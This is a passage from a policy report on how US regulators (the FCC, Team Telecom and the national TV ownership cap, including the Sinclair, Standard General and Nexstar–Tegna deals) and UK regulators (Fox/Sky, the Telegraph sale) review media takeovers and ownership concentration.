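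Tribune ended the agreement on August 8, less than three weeks after the FCC released the order, and sued Sinclair for mishandling the regulatory review. Former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler wrote in *To uphold its integrity, the Trump FCC must proceed with Sinclair hearing* that the case could be worth a billion dollars. The FCC had stopped the largest broadcaster's expansion without refusing any application and before a judge had heard any evidence.

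### Standard General and Tegna

The FCC's Media Bureau issued the hearing order against Standard General on February 24, 2023, about ten months after the public notice. The bureau raised two questions, one about cable fees and one about jobs, and did not dispute that Kim would control the company.

The first question was about the order in which the parties planned to close the deal. Cable and satellite companies pay stations for permission to carry them, and some contracts have a clause that moves a newly acquired station onto the buyer's existing terms. Standard General planned to take over a Boston station from Cox Media Group just before acquiring Tegna. Opponents argued that the parties chose this order to trigger such clauses and raise fees across Tegna's stations. The second question was whether the new owner would cut staff at local stations.

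Standard General's financing was due to expire on May 22, 87 days after the order. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, both Republicans, wrote that no broadcast license transfer in 30 years had completed the hearing process in under 358 days, and that the average was 799. Standard General made the same point when it appealed to the commissioners, arguing that the order "in effect denies" the applications, according to Next TV's *Standard General Makes Formal Appeal to FCC on Tegna Deal*. It also argued that the Constitution did not allow the FCC to send the case to a judge whom the president could not remove.

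The judge held an initial conference in April but suspended the hearing before taking any evidence, because too little time remained before the deal expired. The parties terminated the merger agreement on May 22. The FCC's *Order Terminating Proceeding* (2023) closed the case as moot on June 1, although Standard General was willing to continue. TV Technology reported that Tegna was entitled to a $136 million termination fee from Standard General. Tegna remained independent until the station group Nexstar bid for it.

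The FCC had a legal answer to the complaint about timing. The statute required a hearing if the agency could not find that the deal served the public interest, and private lenders' deadlines could not shorten that process. But the unions and Common Cause had raised both issues in June 2022. If the staff had ordered a hearing that summer, the parties would have had most of a year to complete it. The FCC also aims to decide transactions within 180 days, and it took well over that to reach a decision that left the deal unresolved.

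Cruz and McMorris Rodgers objected that staff had made the decision without a vote of the commissioners, who had voted on the Sinclair order. They also cited press reports that outside interests wanted the FCC to block Standard General so that Byron Allen, a media owner and Democratic donor, could buy Tegna instead. Section 310(d) would have barred the FCC from considering Allen's interest. In their letter, they offered no direct evidence that the FCC had done so, and asked for its communications with Allen. The suspicion was hard to disprove because the hearing order ended the deal without findings that anyone could check.

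Hearing orders are also difficult to challenge in court because, unlike formal refusals, they are not final decisions that an applicant can appeal. The applicant has to wait for the case to finish, and its financing may expire first.

### Team Telecom's security review

The FCC relies on other agencies to judge whether a foreign investor threatens national security. For years, officials from several departments did this as an informal group called Team Telecom. President Trump made the group a formal committee in April 2020 through Executive Order 13913, but it is still commonly called Team Telecom.

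The White House's *Executive Order Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* makes the Attorney General the committee's chair and the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security its other standing members. The Treasury, State and Commerce departments are among its advisers. When the FCC refers an application, the Director of National Intelligence writes an assessment of the threat. The committee then has 120 days for an initial review. If it finds a risk that its standard conditions would not cover, it may take another 90 days for a second assessment.

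The committee can tell the FCC that it has no objection, recommend refusal, or recommend approval subject to a mitigation agreement. These agreements contain binding promises on matters such as data access, staffing and audits. To recommend refusal or conditions, it needs "credible evidence" of a risk to security or law enforcement. The FCC makes the final decision.

The two periods add up to 210 days, but a review can last much longer. The first 120 days begin only when the Attorney General decides that the applicant has answered all the committee's questions, and the order doesn't limit how long the questioning may last. HWG (2020), a law firm with telecom clients, warned days after the order that the deadlines "could prove meaningless in practice" because questioning could go on for months or years. The Department of Justice's *Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* adds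 that complicated cases may take extra time if members or advisers disagree. The timetable was still an improvement on the informal process, under which the FCC took from 2011 to 2019 to refuse a Section 214 application from China Mobile, a state-owned Chinese carrier.

The executive order also lets the committee review an existing license by majority vote and recommend that the FCC change or revoke it. In 2021, the FCC revoked the Section 214 authorization that had allowed China Telecom, another state-owned carrier, to operate. It cited the company's ties to the Chinese government and its "lack of candor, trustworthiness, and reliability" (quoted in a 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party).

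Neither decision removed the carriers from American networks. *Stranger Pings* (2026), an investigative report by the House Select Committee on China, found that China Mobile, China Telecom and a third carrier, China Unicom, still had equipment in American data centers and connections to other networks. The FCC's decisions covered only telecom services that need authorization under Section 214, so the carriers could go on using private network services and rented space for routers, which don't need it.

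The committee's staff interviewed eight employees under oath and examined internet routing records. They found that China Telecom's call center in Shanghai logged complaints from American customers, and that the company's American subsidiary kept no traffic logs of its own. A compliance officer at China Unicom's American subsidiary said the subsidiary could agree to obey American law but could not guarantee that its parent would.

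This evidence shows that the Chinese parent companies had access to American networks and that American staff would have struggled to detect misuse. The committee said only that the remaining equipment could have made it easier for Chinese hackers to break into American phone networks in the Salt Typhoon campaign. The evidence does not establish that the three companies helped the hackers. Beijing disputes the findings, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*. The committee wants Congress to give the government authority over the remaining equipment and to let Team Telecom review private commercial arrangements.

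### Checking whether companies keep their promises

A mitigation agreement has force mainly because the FCC can make it a condition of the license. In June 2024, the FCC settled with Liberty Latin America, a telecom company that had broken promises about customer data in its 2020 agreement with Team Telecom, according to JD Supra's *Data Security is National Security*. Marlink, a satellite communications company, also broke an agreement with Team Telecom, and the FCC imposed a financial penalty and a compliance plan, the National Law Review reported. Regulators do sometimes catch violations, but these cases don't show how many they miss.

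The executive order requires Team Telecom to monitor its agreements, but with methods that do not "unduly constrain Committee resources". More is known about monitoring at CFIUS, which uses similar agreements and includes all three departments that make up Team Telecom. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of five CFIUS agencies, chosen for the number of agreements they managed.

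Officials at three of the five agencies told the auditors they lacked the resources to keep up with or expand their monitoring and enforcement work, according to WTTL's *CFIUS Volume Growth Calls for Reforms*. Officials at two said they could not meet their own targets for site visits, which the agencies considered essential for some agreements. A missed target is fairly concrete evidence of a shortage, even though agencies that want bigger budgets have an incentive to report one.

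In November 2024, an official at the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, said that it had nearly doubled its monitoring team over several years, and that companies had begun to see more site visits and could expect the increase to continue (MLex, 2026). An agreement may last for as long as the foreign investor keeps its stake, but the number of staff who check it depends on each year's budget. The agencies also have less bargaining power after a deal closes, because they can no longer hold it up until the buyer accepts their terms. Instead, they must detect a violation and then choose between a fine, which a large company may be able to afford, and revocation, which may disrupt service for customers who did nothing wrong.

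### Owners who never sell

The main strength of Sections 310(d) and 214 is that they require consent before a deal closes. The regulator can examine the buyer's plans while the companies are still separate, so it does not have to break up a merged business if it finds a problem. Delay mostly hurts the parties, which gives them a reason to answer questions fully. With the Chinese carriers, the government had to act after the fact, and it was still trying to find and remove their equipment years after deciding that they were a threat.

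An owner who keeps control of a station never has to file a transfer application. That owner can replace the station's editors, change its political line or become dependent on a government contract without triggering FCC review under Section 310(d). License renewal allows a separate review, but the FCC has less leverage then because no sale is waiting on its approval and the station stays on the air in the meantime. Under a rule that reviewed only transfers, an AI developer that became powerful under its founders would not be reviewed for as long as they kept control.

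Sinclair's case shows how quickly scrutiny can end when there is no longer a deal to approve. The FCC had questioned the company's honesty, which bore on its fitness to hold the stations it already owned. After the Tribune deal collapsed, the agency's enforcement staff told the judge they would not object if he canceled the hearing, because no licenses were changing hands, according to Next TV's *Sinclair Hearing in Limbo*. Wheeler argued that the hearing should continue. In 2020 the FCC issued an order closing the matter without a full examination of Sinclair's candor. In a dissent published by the FCC, one commissioner wrote that the order "ensures we will never know" the result of such an examination, which might have ranged from an admonition to the loss of Sinclair's licenses.

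Team Telecom's power to reopen licenses fills part of this gap, and the FCC used its own power to revoke China Telecom's license without waiting for a sale. But the executive order covers only licenses that the FCC granted after referring the application to the security agencies. Team Telecom therefore cannot reopen the license of a wholly American owner whose application was never referred, even if that owner later comes to depend on a foreign government for money or business.

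## Did limits on holding many outlets keep ownership dispersed?

A company could acquire hundreds of stations by getting each purchase approved separately, so American regulators have also limited how many outlets one owner may hold, both within a city and across the country. In 1983 nobody could own more than seven television stations, but in March 2026 FCC staff approved a purchase that would leave one company with 259, about one in seven of the country's full-power stations.

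Ownership stayed dispersed while the limits were strict. Most of the later consolidation was legal, because Congress, the FCC and the courts raised, waived or struck down the limits.

### Limits within one market

The local limits apply to television markets, which the ratings company Nielsen draws around cities and their surroundings. An owner may normally hold at most two full-power stations in a market. For years, two further conditions made it hard to own even two. The eight-voices test required eight independently owned stations to remain in the market after the purchase. The top-four rule barred one owner from holding two of the four highest-rated stations, which are usually the ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox affiliates.

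The FCC first abolished the eight-voices test in 2017, in an order published as *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018). The top-four rule lasted until 2025. The FCC had decided in December 2023 to keep it, but broadcasters sued, and a federal appeals court held in *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC* that keeping the rule was arbitrary. The court left the two-station limit in place.

A 1975 cross-ownership rule barred anyone from owning both a daily newspaper and a broadcast station whose signal covered the newspaper's home city. It applied mainly to new combinations, so most existing owners kept theirs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1978. It served plurality more directly than competition, because a newspaper and a television station sell somewhat different products to advertisers, but a city may lose one of its few independent newsrooms if both have the same owner.

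### What the national cap counted

In 1941 the FCC set the first national limit at three television stations per owner. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a July draft of the order repealing the cap, describes the later changes. The limit rose to five stations in 1944 and seven in 1954. In 1984 the FCC raised it to twelve and planned to drop it after six years, reasoning that cable and new stations had given viewers plenty of choice, but Congress blocked the phase-out.

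Under a limit on the number of stations, a station in New York counts the same as one in rural Texas. In 1985 the FCC therefore added a second limit, which barred one owner's stations from reaching more than 25% of the country's television households. The FCC counted a station as reaching every household in its market, whether or not anyone there watched it. A second station in the same market added nothing to the owner's total.

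The FCC also created the UHF discount. Television stations broadcast on either very high frequency (VHF) or ultra high frequency (UHF) channels, and in the analog era UHF signals reached fewer homes. The FCC therefore counted only half the households in a UHF station's market. Suppose a group owns VHF stations in markets with 20% of the country's households, and UHF stations in other markets with 38%:

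| Type of station | Actual share of households | Share counted toward the cap |
|---|---|---|
| VHF | 20% | 20% |
| UHF | 38% | 19% |
| Total | 58% | 39% |

The group would comply with a 39% cap even though its markets contained most American households. A group that owned only UHF stations could reach 78% of households.

The technical reason for the discount disappeared in June 2009, when full-power stations finished converting to digital broadcasting, for which UHF channels are at least as good as VHF. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016, which halved a UHF owner's possible reach. Under new leadership, it restored the discount in April 2017, reasoning that it could not remove the discount without also reconsidering the cap. Opponents sued, but a court dismissed the case in 2018 because they lacked standing. Sinclair filed its applications to buy Tribune two months after the discount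 returned. Without the discount, a company reaching 72% of households would have had to sell far more stations to comply with the cap.

### Congress and the courts move the limits

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 raised the television audience cap from 25% to 35% and removed the limit on how many television stations one company could own. It also ended the national radio limit of 20 AM and 20 FM stations per owner. Within a few years, Clear Channel owned more than a thousand radio stations. The FCC calls its experience with radio since then positive, but Clear Channel's growth shows how quickly ownership can concentrate after Congress removes a national limit.

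The 1996 Act also required the FCC to review its ownership rules every two years, so the agency had to keep finding reasons for old limits. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in a case brought by Fox that the FCC had not justified keeping the cap at 35%.

The FCC raised the national cap to 45% in 2003. By then it had concluded that a national cap did little for competition or diversity of views, since viewers choose among the stations in their own market. It kept a cap to protect localism. The national networks own some stations and supply programs to affiliates, which are stations owned by other companies. If a network could buy stations everywhere, it would need no affiliates, and local owners would lose the power to refuse a network program that did not suit their viewers.

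Congress objected to a cap of 45%, and in January 2004 it set the cap at 39%. Tom DeLay, then House majority leader, negotiated that figure with Senator Ted Stevens. Congress also removed the cap from the periodic reviews, which it rescheduled to every four years.

The lawsuit over the rest of the FCC's 2003 changes lasted, in successive rounds, until 2021. It is named after the Prometheus Radio Project, which supports community radio. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeatedly sent the FCC's attempts to loosen the rules back to the agency. In 2017 the FCC repealed the newspaper ban and a similar limit on owning radio and television stations together. The court threw out that order in 2019 because the FCC had not properly examined the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The FCC then restored the old rules, according to Radio Online's *FCC Order Reinstates 2016 Quadrennial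 Media Ownership Rules*.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Third Circuit in April 2021. It held that the FCC had made a reasonable prediction from the thin evidence it had, and that the law does not generally require agencies to commission their own studies. FCC staff then reinstated the 2017 changes, which ended the newspaper ban.

Litigation had kept the ban in force for most of the 18 years after the FCC first tried to relax it. Courts faulted the agency's reasoning but never held that the public needed the ban. Once the Supreme Court accepted a lower standard of proof, the ban had little legal protection left.

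### Sidecars

Some groups have exceeded the local limits through a sidecar, a separate company that holds a station's license while a larger group runs the station. Suppose a group owns two stations in a city and wants a third. The sidecar buys the third station's license, often with a loan that the group guarantees. The group sells the station's advertising under a joint sales agreement, supplies its news and back-office staff under a shared services agreement, and holds an option to buy the station if the limit is relaxed. Sinclair's proposed sales to Cunningham and Steve Fader had several of these features.

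The FCC can deal with sidecars by investigating who has actual control, which is slow and uncertain, or by writing an attribution rule, which specifies when a contract or small stake counts as ownership. Under the rule for joint sales agreements, a station that sold more than 15% of a neighboring station's advertising time counted as an owner of that neighbor. The FCC repealed that rule in the same 2017 order, restored it after the 2019 ruling and dropped it again in 2021. Each change could alter whether an existing contract complied with the local limit.

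Sidecars also make ownership figures unreliable, because a list of license holders shows more independent owners than there are. Viewers may notice little difference between a sidecar and an outright purchase, since linked stations often run much of the same news. Demand for sidecars should fall if the FCC lets groups own the extra stations, as it did on a large scale in 2026.

### Nexstar buys Tegna

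Nexstar, which already owned about 200 stations, agreed in August 2025 to buy Tegna for $6.2 billion. Standard General had failed to acquire Tegna two years earlier. Nexstar's purchase broke both the national and local ownership limits. Nexstar would reach 54.5% of households even after the UHF discount, and it sought to own more than two stations in 23 markets, including Dallas, Houston, Washington and Phoenix.

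FCC staff waived both limits on March 19, 2026, less than four months after opening the applications to public comment. According to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026), the Media Bureau expected a larger Nexstar to invest more in local news and to bargain on more equal terms with Comcast, Disney, Paramount and Fox, which own the four big networks. Nexstar promised to sell six stations, to broadcast more local news in the markets it was acquiring, and to let cable and satellite companies extend their contracts at existing rates for a limited period. The bureau adopted none of the conditions that opponents proposed, including the cable company Optimum's request that it make enforcement of the sidecar rules a condition of approval.

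The bureau stressed that Nexstar would own less than 15% of American television stations. This is accurate but understates Nexstar's influence, because it counts a small-town station the same as one in Dallas. The 54.5% figure overstates that influence. Broadcasters point out that not every household they reach is watching, and that only a small percentage of Americans are watching broadcast stations at any given minute, even in prime time. The local figures are stronger evidence of concentration, since Nexstar would still own three or more stations in 21 markets after the promised sales.

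The states and DirecTV, a satellite television company, challenged the merger under antitrust law in a federal court in California. On April 17, after Nexstar had closed the purchase, the judge issued a preliminary injunction that required it to keep Tegna separate. Commissioner Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, notes that Nexstar had told the court its contracts obliged it to raise the fees for Tegna's stations. Opponents of Standard General's bid had predicted that the same kind of clause would raise fees.

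Nexstar appealed, arguing that the judge had no reason to freeze the whole business because the two companies competed in only 31 local markets (Patton, 2026, *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction*).

On July 9, the D.C. Circuit dismissed separate appeals of the FCC's approval because the full commission had not yet ruled on a request to review its staff's decision. The court also declined to suspend the approval in the meantime, partly because the California injunction already protected the opponents, and refused to order the commission to rule faster. The FCC had thus waived a congressional limit without a commissioners' vote, and opponents could not yet get a court to decide whether the waiver was lawful.

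On August 6 the commissioners voted 2–1 to abolish the cap. The same day, the California judge found that Nexstar had violated the injunction by making appointments to Tegna's board (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). Three Nexstar officials had joined the board without the companies telling the court, according to Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*. Keeping two companies separate after a sale evidently takes close supervision, even under a court order.

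The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, heard Nexstar's appeal on November 17 (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The court had not ruled by early December. The antitrust trial is due to begin in July 2027.

### Can the FCC repeal a number set by Congress?

The repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027, unless a court stops it. In late November, a coalition that includes Free Press, journalists' unions and both branches of the Writers Guild asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the repeal, according to *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule* (Butts, 2026). Two trade groups, the American Television Alliance and the cable association NCTA, challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, according to *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (Jacobson, 2026).

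The FCC bases its claim that it can revise the cap on the wording of the 2004 law. Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" to set the cap at 39%, but did not itself forbid anyone to exceed that figure, and an agency that can modify a rule can normally modify it again. The D.C. Circuit took this view of the earlier 35% cap in 2002, calling it a starting point and saying Congress could have put the cap "in the statute itself" if it wanted to bind the agency. In 2004 Congress changed the number and left the instruction as it was. The FCC had already claimed the power to revise the cap in 2016, under a Democratic chairman.

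Gomez, who cast the dissenting vote, replied that the 2002 ruling depended on the FCC's duty to review the cap, a duty Congress removed two years later. The 2004 law also gave owners two years to comply if they exceeded 39% by acquiring stations. And it barred the FCC from using forbearance, its power to stop enforcing parts of a statute, on the cap. Forbearance applies to statutes, so the ban would have had little purpose if Congress regarded the cap as an ordinary FCC rule.

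The forbearance clause is the opponents' best evidence, because it is hard to explain if the FCC's reading is right. Their argument about the periodic reviews is weaker, because ending a duty to review a rule does not necessarily end the power to change it. The Third Circuit said in 2004 that the FCC might still reconsider the UHF discount outside those reviews. Several Republicans agree with Gomez. DeLay has written that the cap is a statute, and Mike O'Rielly, a former commissioner who worked on the 2004 compromise, also concluded that the FCC could not change it.

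Many of the cap's defenders have a commercial interest in it. Ten state cable associations asked the FCC in October to suspend the repeal. The Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026) argues that bigger station groups will charge cable companies more and black out their channels more often during disputes. Cable companies would pass at least some of the higher fees on to customers. Their interest helps explain why an old rule about diversity of views has such well-funded support, though it does not make the legal argument wrong.

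### Fixed limits against case-by-case review

One argument for repeal is that station groups compete for advertising and sports rights with companies the cap didn't cover, such as Netflix and YouTube. Those companies can reach every household with an internet connection, and 83% of American adults use streaming services. The FCC also argues that the cap never protected local choice. If Nexstar buys a station in a city where it owns none, it replaces another owner, so the number of independent owners there stays the same.

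The argument about local choice is sound but incomplete, because it does not account for the effect of one owner's decisions across many cities. An owner can send the same commentary to stations in a hundred markets without changing the number of local owners in any of them. The streaming argument is also weaker for news than for entertainment. The FCC's figures show 200 million active websites and 2.3 million podcasts, but not how many of these have reporters covering city council meetings. They also show that some older alternatives have shrunk, with cable falling from 68.5 million subscribers in 2000 to 35.3 million now.

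Gomez cites newspapers as a warning about consolidation. The largest chains increased their share of the industry from one-third to 70%, and over roughly the same period the country lost more than 3,300 newspapers. This counts against the claim that consolidation saves local news, but it does not prove that consolidation caused the losses, since owners may have merged because their papers were already failing.

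The repeal may also weaken the local stations it is meant to help. The FCC says larger station groups will be able to stand up to the networks. But the networks own stations too, and without a national cap they may try to buy their affiliates. The FCC answers that it can refuse such a deal and that streaming already gives the networks another way to reach viewers.

Supporters of case-by-case review say it is more precise than a fixed cap. An owner that reaches 45% of households and has strong newsrooms may serve the public better than one that reaches 30% and has no newsrooms, yet under a fixed cap only the first would need a waiver. Antitrust courts can also examine individual markets, as the California court has done with Nexstar and Tegna. But antitrust law is mostly about competition, and a merger between two groups that own stations in entirely different cities removes no local competitor,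 however much of the country the combined company covers.

Case-by-case review is precise only if the reviewer examines the disputed effects, and the record on cable fees is poor. When opponents of the Nexstar deal warned about fees, the Media Bureau said such concerns belonged in a general rulemaking. When the same concerns came up in the rulemaking on the cap, the FCC said it could deal with them when reviewing individual deals. Gomez cites the pay-television lobby's count of nine proceedings since February 2026 in which the bureau declined to consider the issue.

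The two bids for Tegna show how much the outcome of a review depends on who conducts it. In 2023, possible fee increases were one of the Media Bureau's two reasons for sending Standard General's bid to a hearing. In 2026, the same bureau decided that fee increases did not warrant a hearing on Nexstar's bid, although Nexstar was far larger and was breaking two ownership limits that Standard General was not accused of breaking. The deals differed in their details, and Nexstar had offered to extend existing rates, but a company planning a purchase could hardly have predicted both outcomes from the public-interest test.

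A fixed limit gives officials less to bargain with and lets buyers know in advance what they may own. It can also make evasion easier to detect. Sinclair had to sell stations to comply with numerical limits, so the FCC could ask whether the buyers were in fact independent. Without a limit, Sinclair would have had no reason to arrange those sales, and the FCC would have had to argue about how large a broadcaster should be.

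Fixed limits still allow bargaining, but over the rule itself. The national limit changed in 1944, 1954, 1984, 1985, 1996 and 2004, and nearly every change allowed owners to grow. Those changes applied to every owner, and Congress pushed back twice when the FCC went further than Congress wanted. The 2026 waiver benefited one company, in return for promises it had negotiated with the agency. If the courts uphold the repeal, negotiating such promises will become the normal procedure for large television deals. Radio may follow, since the FCC plans to vote on its remaining radio limits on December 17 (Jacobson, 2026, *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview*).

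## How do the UK and the EU judge a media takeover?

The United Kingdom also reviews media mergers case by case, but it divides the work among a minister, a media regulator and a competition regulator. An Act of Parliament lists the grounds they may consider. In the United States, the FCC does most of the work itself under a general public-interest test. The British review applies to mergers rather than license transfers, so it also covers newspapers, which need no license. The European Union has required its member states to carry out similar reviews since August 2025, but most had no new law in force by spring 2026.

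### The British procedure

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) handles most British mergers alone. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, however, the culture secretary may intervene in a media merger on listed public-interest grounds. DCMS's *Proposed acquisition of the Telegraph Media Group Holdings Limited by Axel Springer* (2026), a letter from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, gives the four that apply to newspapers:

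- accurate presentation of news
- free expression of opinion
- a sufficient plurality of views in the news media
- a sufficient plurality of people in control of the media serving each audience

Another ground, for mergers that involve broadcasters, is the owners' commitment to broadcasting standards.

The minister starts the review by issuing a public interest intervention notice. The CMA reports on competition and on whether the Act covers the deal, while Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, reports on the media grounds. The minister can then clear the deal, accept promises from the companies, or refer it to the CMA for a longer investigation, in which a panel decides whether the deal is likely to harm the public interest and recommends a remedy.

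The minister, who is a politician, decides whether to begin the review and makes the final decision. The CMA's finding that the Act covers the deal is binding, but the minister only has to take its other conclusions into account. DCMS's *Update on the proposed acquisition of Telegraph Media Group Holdings* (2026) calls the minister's role "quasi-judicial", meaning that the minister must act independently and follow a fair process.

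### Measuring plurality

The Act requires "sufficient" plurality but does not define the term. Ofcom's *Measuring media plurality* describes the evidence the regulator uses: the number of news sources available, how much people use them, their estimated influence on opinion, and context such as a company's internal rules.

Two of the measures of use, reach and share of reference, are easy to confuse. Reach is the percentage of people who use a source at all in a given period. Share of reference is a source's portion of all the news use that people report in a survey, taking account of how often they use each source. Suppose one person uses the BBC seven times a week and The Sun three times, and another uses the BBC and Sky News five times each. The Sun and Sky News each reach half of the audience. An owner of both would reach everyone but have only 8 of the 20 uses, a 40% share of reference.

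Some mergers barely change these figures. In 2020 Ofcom reviewed the purchase of the i newspaper by DMGT, the owner of the Daily Mail. DMGT's share of reference rose from 3.57% to 3.63%, and Ofcom advised the minister that plurality concerns did not justify a longer investigation.

The figures are least reliable for online news, because people forget what they have read. In one CMA comparison, 5% of survey respondents reported using the Sky News website, while tracking software put its monthly reach at 21%. People may also attribute news inconsistently. Someone who reads a BBC article in Apple News may report using the BBC, Apple or both. Ofcom has since changed its survey to prompt people about news they came across by chance, so its 2025–26 figures are not comparable with earlier ones. These errors matter more as people turn to online news, which 70% of British adults used in 2025, slightly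 more than used television, according to MediaCat's *UK adults spend 61 minutes per day consuming news*.

### Fox's bid for Sky

In December 2016, 21st Century Fox offered to buy the 61% of Sky it did not already own. Sky ran a large pay-television business and Sky News. The Murdoch Family Trust held about 39% of the votes in both Fox and News Corp, the publisher of The Times and The Sun. Rupert Murdoch's American citizenship did not prevent the bid, because Britain had dropped its general restrictions on foreign ownership of broadcasters in 2003.

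The minister intervened in March 2017 on grounds of plurality and commitment to broadcasting standards. Ofcom was concerned only about plurality, but the minister referred both issues to the CMA in September (DCMS, *Public Interest Decisions by the Secretary of State*, 2018).

The trust's holding in Fox would stay below half of the votes. The CMA's *21st Century Fox, Inc and Sky Plc* (2018) therefore examined how much more influence the family could exercise over Sky, whatever it intended at the time. Before the purchase, independent directors and other shareholders limited Fox's influence over Sky. Afterwards, Fox would be able to set Sky News's budget and influence senior appointments. The CMA panel gave the family's future power more weight than its past conduct, because the law allows a plurality review only when there is a merger, and lost plurality is hard to restore.

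These were the panel's main figures for the largest news providers:

| Provider | Reach | Share of reference |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 77% | 42% |
| ITN, which makes news for ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 | 39% | 11% |
| Sky News and News Corp combined | 31% | 10% |
| DMGT | 17% | 4% |

Fox argued that a 10% share was too small to matter. The CMA replied that the share could be as high as 13% once adjusted for news read through social media, Sky's supply of radio bulletins and the time people spend on each source. It also said that the trust would be the only owner with significant control of news on television, in print, online and on radio, and that a story in The Sun would carry more weight if Sky News repeated it. The BBC could not fully balance this influence, because it has to be impartial and owns no newspaper. The family and News Corp's representatives had also met ministers much more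 often than other newspaper owners had.

Fox complained that every adjustment raised its share, and proposed others that would have lowered it, such as one to reflect the editorial independence of The Times. The panel rejected that one because it was measuring how many owners controlled the news, not how much their titles differed. It accepted that the Murdoch papers had taken different positions on the EU referendum, but worried that they might coordinate in subtler ways, such as by choosing the same stories to promote or ignore. That concern is plausible but very hard to disprove. A commentary on the case in openDemocracy described Ofcom's earlier judgment on plurality as "deficient in all kinds of ways".

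The panel admitted that no set of figures could define sufficient plurality. Fox could not have calculated in advance whether its bid would pass, and a different panel might have accepted a 10% share. But the panel published its reasoning at length, along with hearing transcripts and Fox's objections, so outsiders could see which judgments decided the case.

The CMA cleared Fox on broadcasting standards. Campaigners had cited phone hacking at Murdoch's British newspapers and allegations of sexual harassment at Fox News. The CMA called these matters serious but gave more weight to Fox's record under British broadcasting rules.

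### Why promises were not enough

Fox offered three remedies. The first was a "firewall" of promises to protect the independence of Sky News. The second was to make Sky News a separate company that Fox still owned, and the third was to sell Sky News to Disney, which had agreed to buy much of Fox's business. The panel also considered blocking the whole deal.

The CMA rejected the first two because Sky News would still depend on Fox for money and because the promises would be hard to enforce. Fox had already set up a committee of independent directors to approve any change in the head of Sky News. The CMA noted that these directors had little experience of British television news, so Rupert and James Murdoch would probably have considerable influence over the choice. Paramount's promise of an independent editorial board for CBS News and CNN has a similar weakness.

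A sale would remove the family's control and require no later monitoring. The panel preferred it to a ban because Disney's ownership would make the future of Sky News more certain. In June 2018 the minister accepted the recommendation, according to the CMA's *21st Century Fox / Sky merger inquiry* (2017). The process had taken almost 18 months. Comcast outbid Fox for Sky that September, so the Disney remedy was never tested.

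### Foreign states and the Telegraph

A British minister can also intervene to keep foreign governments out of newspapers. These rules grew out of the sale of the Telegraph. The bank Lloyds took control of the newspaper's parent company in June 2023 to recover debts from the Barclay family. RedBird IMI, a venture between RedBird Capital and investors backed by Abu Dhabi, repaid the debts and gained an option to buy the paper. The Telegraph's editor, Chris Evans, led a newsroom revolt that helped persuade the government to change the law, according to *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal* (Tobitt, 2026).

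The new regime came into force in May 2024 and applied from March 13 of that year. It requires the minister to intervene, which is optional under the ordinary rules, if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a deal would give a foreign state control or influence over a newspaper or news magazine. If the CMA confirms the suspicion, the minister must block or undo the deal, no matter how much money it would bring to the newsroom. The FCC, by contrast, could weigh the benefits of Gulf money when it reviewed Paramount.

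A complete ban would also have covered small holdings by sovereign wealth funds, so in July 2025 Parliament approved an exception for state-owned investors with up to 15% of a newspaper's shares or votes. DCMS's *Media Mergers Legislation* (2025) explains that these investors must be passive and may not, for instance, appoint directors. The UK government said ministers chose 15% after hearing that the previous government's proposed thresholds could discourage investment.

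The exception left a gap because four unrelated states could each buy 15% and together own 60% of a newspaper, even if none had any say in running it. The UK government called this a remote risk but drafted further regulations to address it. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) objected that neither the exception nor the new draft properly dealt with stakes held through other companies.

The new law stopped RedBird IMI from taking over the Telegraph, but the venture still held its option and needed the minister's consent to sell it. RedBird Capital tried to buy the paper with Abu Dhabi as a minority investor and withdrew in November 2025. DMGT then offered £500 million for the paper, which would have put it under the same owner as the Daily Mail, Metro and The i Paper (Michael West Media, *UK halts Daily Mail-Telegraph deal over public interest*, 2026).

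In February 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, intervened on both plurality grounds and asked Ofcom and the CMA to report by June 10. On March 6, without waiting for those reports, the seller told Nandy it would accept an offer from Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild and Politico. Nandy approved the sale of the option on April 14 and said she did not intend to open a review, according to DCMS's *Proposed sale of the Telegraph to Axel Springer update* (2026). The £575 million purchase closed on June 30, three years after Lloyds took control.

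Axel Springer got a decision in less than six weeks, while DMGT faced a review of about four months because it already owned several national newspapers. Press Gazette reported that slow regulation was one reason the seller preferred Axel Springer, though Axel Springer's offer was also £75 million higher. The DMGT bid collapsed before Ofcom reported on it, so the review contributed to the outcome without a finding that the bid would have harmed plurality. Standard General's bid for Tegna had ended in much the same way.

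### Judging the owner without a deal

Two British rules for broadcasters apply even when nobody is buying or selling. One requires Ofcom to remain satisfied that a license holder is "fit and proper". Ofcom applied this test to Sky in 2012, after the phone-hacking scandal, and criticized James Murdoch's conduct but left the license in place. Ten years later it revoked the license of RT, a channel funded by the Russian state, because it found that the license holder was not fit and proper. The test applies to owners who never sell, whom American transfer reviews do not cover, but it gives the regulator a great deal of discretion.

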